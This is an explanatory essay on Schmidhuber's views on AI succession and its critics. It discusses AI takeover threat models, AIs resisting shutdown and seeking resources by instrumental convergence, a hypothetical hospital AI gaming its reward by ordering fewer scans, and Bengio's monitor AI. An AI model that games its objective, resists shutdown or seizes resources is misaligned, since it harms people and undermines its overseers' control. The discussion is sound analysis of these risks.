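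Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why such views spread. People who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, want to think of themselves as good, and may grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of these tensions and lets them see themselves as heroes. Schmidhuber partly fits this account, since as a boy he wanted to maximise his impact on the world and so decided to build an AI smarter than himself. But he says he told his mother about the plan in the 1970s, long before AI developers faced much public criticism, so the theory may be better at explaining why his audience accepts the view than why he holds it.

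One reader objected that this method could discredit almost any belief, including the belief that AI threatens humanity, since that belief may appeal to people who like feeling they have a secret insight. Kulveit replied that careful reasoning probably explains little of successionism's spread, since almost no philosophers endorse it. A comforting idea can still be true, so the case against succession has to rest on direct arguments.

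Kulveit offers several of these in an appendix. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then treating the likely forms as good. Schmidhuber's case has the same gap, because he gives reasons to value a universe full of curious minds, but his own account of competing AIs gives little assurance that those are the minds that would spread. Kulveit adds that humanity could become much wiser before any handover, that a handover may be irreversible, and that most people want their children to inherit the future.

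Schmidhuber doubts that humanity can make collective choices of this kind. When an audience member in 2024 asked how to prevent malicious uses of AI, he answered that "there is no 'us'", only eight billion people with different opinions. If that also holds for succession, nobody can postpone it, but that wouldn't make succession good.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, responded to Sutton and Google co-founder Larry Page in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) by saying they were "playing dice with humanity's future". He wants to outlaw efforts to build AIs that could overpower people and have "their own self-interest by design". The goal-setting AIs that Schmidhuber hopes for come close to that description.

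*Alignment and succession* makes its case with a parable in which someone offers to replace a forest's trees with plastic ones that have more of every quality a visitor can name, such as greenness or birdsong. The visitor can reasonably refuse, because no list captures everything that makes the forest worth having. One reader replied that the parable assumes a bad replacement, and that a forest with taller trees, more species and no ticks really would be better. Another felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation of that time, and expected both to be equally far from present values. The second reply is probably the best defence of Schmidhuber's attitude. It removes one reason to prefer distant humans to AIs, but it doesn't show that the AIs' lives would be worth having.

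## Why he thinks people have little to fear, and what critics answer

In May 2023, days after the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, Schmidhuber told the Guardian that the rise of AI was inevitable and that people should not fear it. He said that most AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier, and that a moratorium could not work because countries have different goals. He also said he worried more about nuclear weapons. These points concern current and near-future AI. His older argument about the superintelligent AIs he expects later is that they will mostly ignore people.

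### Goats and ants

In a Reddit question session in March 2015, collected in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, Schmidhuber conceded that there is probably "no lasting way of controlling" systems much smarter than humans that pursue their own goals. But he hoped that such systems would seldom come into conflict with people. He argued that agents are interested in those they can compete and collaborate with, as politicians are in other politicians and goats in other goats, so superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in one another. He added that people are much smarter than ants but kill only the few that invade their homes, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. He told the consultancy BCG much the same in 2017.

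Ants weigh less in total than he thought, about a fifth as much as humanity according to a 2022 estimate by the ecologist Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues. They are still abundant, but they are a favourable example because they are small, breed fast and can live in the gaps between human settlements. Larger animals have done much worse. Wild land mammals now have about a seventh of the total mass they had before humans spread across the world, according to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues. People mostly had nothing against these animals, but hunted them for food and took their land. People need farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate, so their position would be more like that of these mammals than that of the ants.

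The physicist Stephen Hawking also compared people to ants, but as a warning. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answer to a teacher who thought the media exaggerated the danger. Hawking said that someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants.

Critics use an idea called instrumental convergence to explain why AIs might harm people while pursuing unrelated goals. According to this idea, agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things, because energy, materials and survival help with almost any goal. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to map the galaxy would both have a use for power stations and a reason to avoid being switched off.

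The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his case for concern on the argument that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computing resources, according to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. This is a problem for Schmidhuber, who said in 2015 that the biggest threat to humans would come from other humans, because similar goals lead to conflict. If Russell is right, AIs and people will both seek resources, even if their other goals differ.

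Schmidhuber argues that space has far more resources than Earth, so advanced robots would have little reason to care about "our puny territory". But the AIs will start on Earth, which has all the mines, power stations and chip factories. In his technical note *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) writes that full self-improvement will require hardware that improves itself in the physical world, as well as software. The first hardware of this kind would almost certainly be on Earth.

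An AI industry on Earth could outgrow the planet quickly. Humanity's power use would have to double only about 13 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the industry started at humanity's level of use and doubled every three months, the pace Schmidhuber's asteroid factories would need, it would be using all of that sunlight after a little over three years. It might move into space before then, but people would be in danger if it moved even slightly too late.

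A better defence is that the AIs would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, since the planet intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI with even a faint wish to keep people alive could leave them that much light. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to this argument in 2024 that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune would be about $77, and that Arnault won't send $77 to everyone who asks. The smallness of the loss matters only if the AI cares about people at least a little, and Schmidhuber argues that it will take hardly any interest in them.

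People might instead protect themselves by trading with AIs. The economist Robin Hanson compared conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations, which contracts and laws usually keep peaceful. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to commentators on his earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers answered that people may have too little to offer such powerful systems, and that the systems may have little reason to respect human law. He pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Trade looks even less likely if AIs find people useless as partners, as Schmidhuber assumes, because such AIs would have no reason to bargain with them.

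### Good intentions

Most AI researchers probably want to make lives longer, healthier and easier. But a system does what its training has led it to do, which can differ from what its makers wanted. For example, a hospital might reward an AI for reducing the number of patients with a recorded diagnosis of cancer. The AI could do this by preventing cancer, but it could do it much sooner by ordering fewer scans, in which case more patients would die even though everyone involved meant well.

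In describing the risk, Russell makes the more general point that human values are very difficult to specify in a utility function. A Gödel machine would make any mistake in that function permanent, since it tends to keep whatever goal it starts with.

Hinton made a related point in September 2026. He said that an AI could come to want to get rid of people even if no bad actor were involved, because it might derive subgoals from the goal it had been given, and getting rid of people could be one of them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He also said that AIs' main concern at present is achieving the goals they are given, not human well-being.

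Schmidhuber also argues that commercial incentives favor AI that is good for humans. In his June 2023 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he said they create "a tremendous bias towards good AI". Companies want to sell products that people like, so even a selfish company has a reason to make its AI helpful.

This commercial pressure is real, but it affects only behaviour that customers can see. An AI that was helpful in normal use and dangerous in rare situations would sell just as well until one of those situations occurred. Armies also buy AI, and they want systems that can harm some humans. The pressure would also fade once AIs set their own goals and no longer needed income from people, which is the future Schmidhuber expects.

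### Whether a moratorium could work

When Schmidhuber spoke to the Guardian, governments and companies were debating a March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers included Yoshua Bengio. The labs did not stop, so Schmidhuber was right about that proposal.

How hard AI is to stop has no bearing on whether it is safe. If a dangerous technology is unstoppable, people have more to fear from it. Many who worried about AI early on agreed with Schmidhuber about bans. The 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists well-known researchers who took the danger seriously, and adds that its author and the leaders of the AI risk movement thought demanding a ban on AI research was foolish.

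Chalmers also doubted that the world could coordinate. His commentator Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people that would stop anyone from building more advanced AI until the risks were better understood. Chalmers objected that an AI Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a smarter ordinary AI would probably exist by the time the Nanny was ready. A worldwide project might avoid this, but he was not sure one was feasible, and he feared that a single breakaway project could make the outcome worse than having no plan. He and Schmidhuber made similar assumptions about human cooperation, but Chalmers concluded that the risks were enormous.

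Countries with different goals can still reach agreements. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although they wanted very different things for the world. Their shared interest in avoiding fallout and limiting the arms race was enough. An AI treaty would be harder to verify, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one training a harmless model. This makes a moratorium difficult, but Schmidhuber's argument that countries have different goals does not show that one is impossible.

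He has left some room for policy, saying in the June 2023 interview that AI "cannot be stopped but it can be channeled" in a way that is good for humankind. To channel it, people have to know which outcomes to avoid, so the risks are worth studying even if he is right about moratoriums.

### Nuclear weapons

In the same interview, Schmidhuber said that AI troubled him far less than weapons that have existed for some 60 years and could destroy civilisation in two hours. This was a reasonable ranking in 2023, when hydrogen bombs existed and AIs that could destroy civilisation did not. It is less helpful for judging the future he forecasts, in which AI far surpasses people within a few decades, because his optimism depends on how nuclear weapons compare with the AIs of 2040.

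Chalmers had already answered a similar argument. Two of his commentators, Drew McDermott and Daniel Dennett, thought people should talk less about the singularity because other topics were more important. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves millions free to think about the environment.

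The two dangers are also connected, since AI could make nuclear war more likely, for example by giving leaders false warnings or less time to decide. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a set of emailed answers online by September 2011, Schmidhuber guessed that the risks from AI were "less predictable" than other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology. That would make AI the harder danger to handle in one respect. When asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out, he said only, "Low for the next few months."

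### What he told Chalmers

The 2011 answers also contain a passage that Schmidhuber used in his own reply to Chalmers, *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012). Chalmers had argued that superintelligent machines would arrive within centuries unless something prevented it. Schmidhuber thought philosophers should stop discussing this so abstractly, because AI research was nearly there. He then wrote that all attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", for the following reasons:

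1. Someone will publish working code for a self-improving AI that accepts any utility function.
2. Many users will give such AIs many different goals, and some of these will conflict with human goals.
3. Physics and the supply of resources will determine which AIs multiply and become dominant.
4. The survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good, because only survivors promote their values.

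Schmidhuber allows that someone could build a friendly AI, and even prove that it is friendly, but says that nobody can stop others from building different ones. This is plausible in a world with no effective regulation, but it is a strange belief for an optimist, since it means that people cannot choose which AIs will dominate.

The last step is the weakest. It may correctly predict what the survivors will say, but that gives nobody today a reason to agree with them. If AIs that covered Earth with factories won the competition, they might well call the result good. If their approval made it good, every possible outcome would be good, and Schmidhuber's claim that the future will be good would be true whichever future came about.

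Chalmers answered only the claim that Gödel machines were close to setting off an intelligence explosion, not this passage. He wrote that past experience suggests some caution about bold claims by AI researchers promoting their own frameworks, and that it gave him pause that the implementation of Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory. He was right about machines that rely on proofs, but self-improving programs that rely on tests have since made progress.

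Chalmers's answer to another commentator, Roman Yampolskiy, is also a good reply to Schmidhuber. Yampolskiy wanted to keep superintelligent AI confined forever. Chalmers thought that someone would probably release one sooner or later, and that it would presumably be better if the first one was benign. Even if hostile AIs are bound to appear eventually, a friendly one that came first might gain enough of a lead to protect people from the rest.

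Readers of the 2011 answers raised a more practical objection. One agreed with the passage but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever finds the recipe should not publish it. In the 2015 Reddit session, someone asked him whether he still believed the passage and whether it would be best to keep such a recipe secret. According to FastML, he replied that the biggest threat to humans would come from other humans, and referred the questioner to his optimistic answer about ants. He did not withdraw the passage or answer the question about secrecy. He favours open-source AI, which would make it easier for many users to do what the passage describes.

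He was more direct about Russell, saying in another answer from the 2015 session, which Slate Star Codex quotes, that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". He explained that a Gödel machine seems to offer a way to shape future superintelligences, because its designer has a chance at the beginning to set it on the right path. But he added that others may give their machines different goals, and that in the resulting competition the goals better suited to the physical universe will "find a niche to survive".

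### Competition and indifference

These statements are hard to reconcile with the reassurance about ants. Schmidhuber expects AIs to ignore Earth because space has more to offer. But if AIs compete for resources, an AI that leaves Earth alone may lose to one that uses it first. Suppose two AIs each double their factories every three months, and one starts a year earlier because it takes over farmland and power stations instead of building on unused land. It will stay 16 times as large as its rival while both grow at that rate, and it can claim most of the asteroid belt. Even if most AIs were indifferent to Earth, the few that were not would still endanger people.

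Competition could also help people, at least at first. People own nearly all the land, power stations and computers, so AIs that serve them well will start out with the most resources. Several AIs might keep each other in check, and some might have the goal of protecting people. Schmidhuber expects AIs to collaborate as well as compete. But these advantages depend on people keeping control of resources, or on friendly AIs staying ahead of the others, and his argument about ants gives no reason to expect either.

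This contest may never happen. In 2011 Schmidhuber thought there was a high chance that, within the next few decades, an AI of human level or below would improve itself to far beyond human intelligence within hours or days. One reader saw a contradiction between this and his belief in many competing AIs, because the first AI to improve that fast could take over before it had any rivals. Another reader answered that the world is big and that an AI without physical means could run into many practical problems. If the first reader is right, the outcome depends on the goal of a single AI, which makes the right path that Schmidhuber mentioned in 2015 extremely important.

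Schmidhuber's position changed more in emphasis than in substance between 2011 and 2025. In 2015 he called Russell's concerns reasonable, but in June 2023 he said that some people who wrote letters about the dangers of AI were just seeking attention. Yet he supported research on alignment, the effort to make AIs pursue the goals people intend, and admitted that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". In the 2025 interview with Tim Scarfe, he again discussed hydrogen bombs and the commercial pressure for friendly AI, and he still thought a single all-powerful AI was unrealistic.

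### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton's concern had not eased by autumn 2026. Puresource News reports that at a New York summit around the start of June he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, the same range he had given in December 2024. He also compared the competition between AI companies to evolution and warned that it could produce beings that are not benevolent. Schmidhuber accepts much of this, including AIs much smarter than people and competition that nobody controls, but he and Hinton disagree about whether the winners would have any reason to harm people. Hinton's percentages are personal judgements, and neither man has a way to calculate the odds.

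Bengio sees the same danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years. But in January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, because his research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on an AI that would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate the risk of harm from another AI's planned action and block the action if the risk was too high.

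This is almost the opposite of the AI that Schmidhuber wants, which sets its own goals. He could also object, as he did in 2012, that a safe design does not stop other people from building unsafe ones. Bengio's proposal to outlaw such AIs is meant to prevent this, but it would work only if countries with different goals agreed to enforce it.
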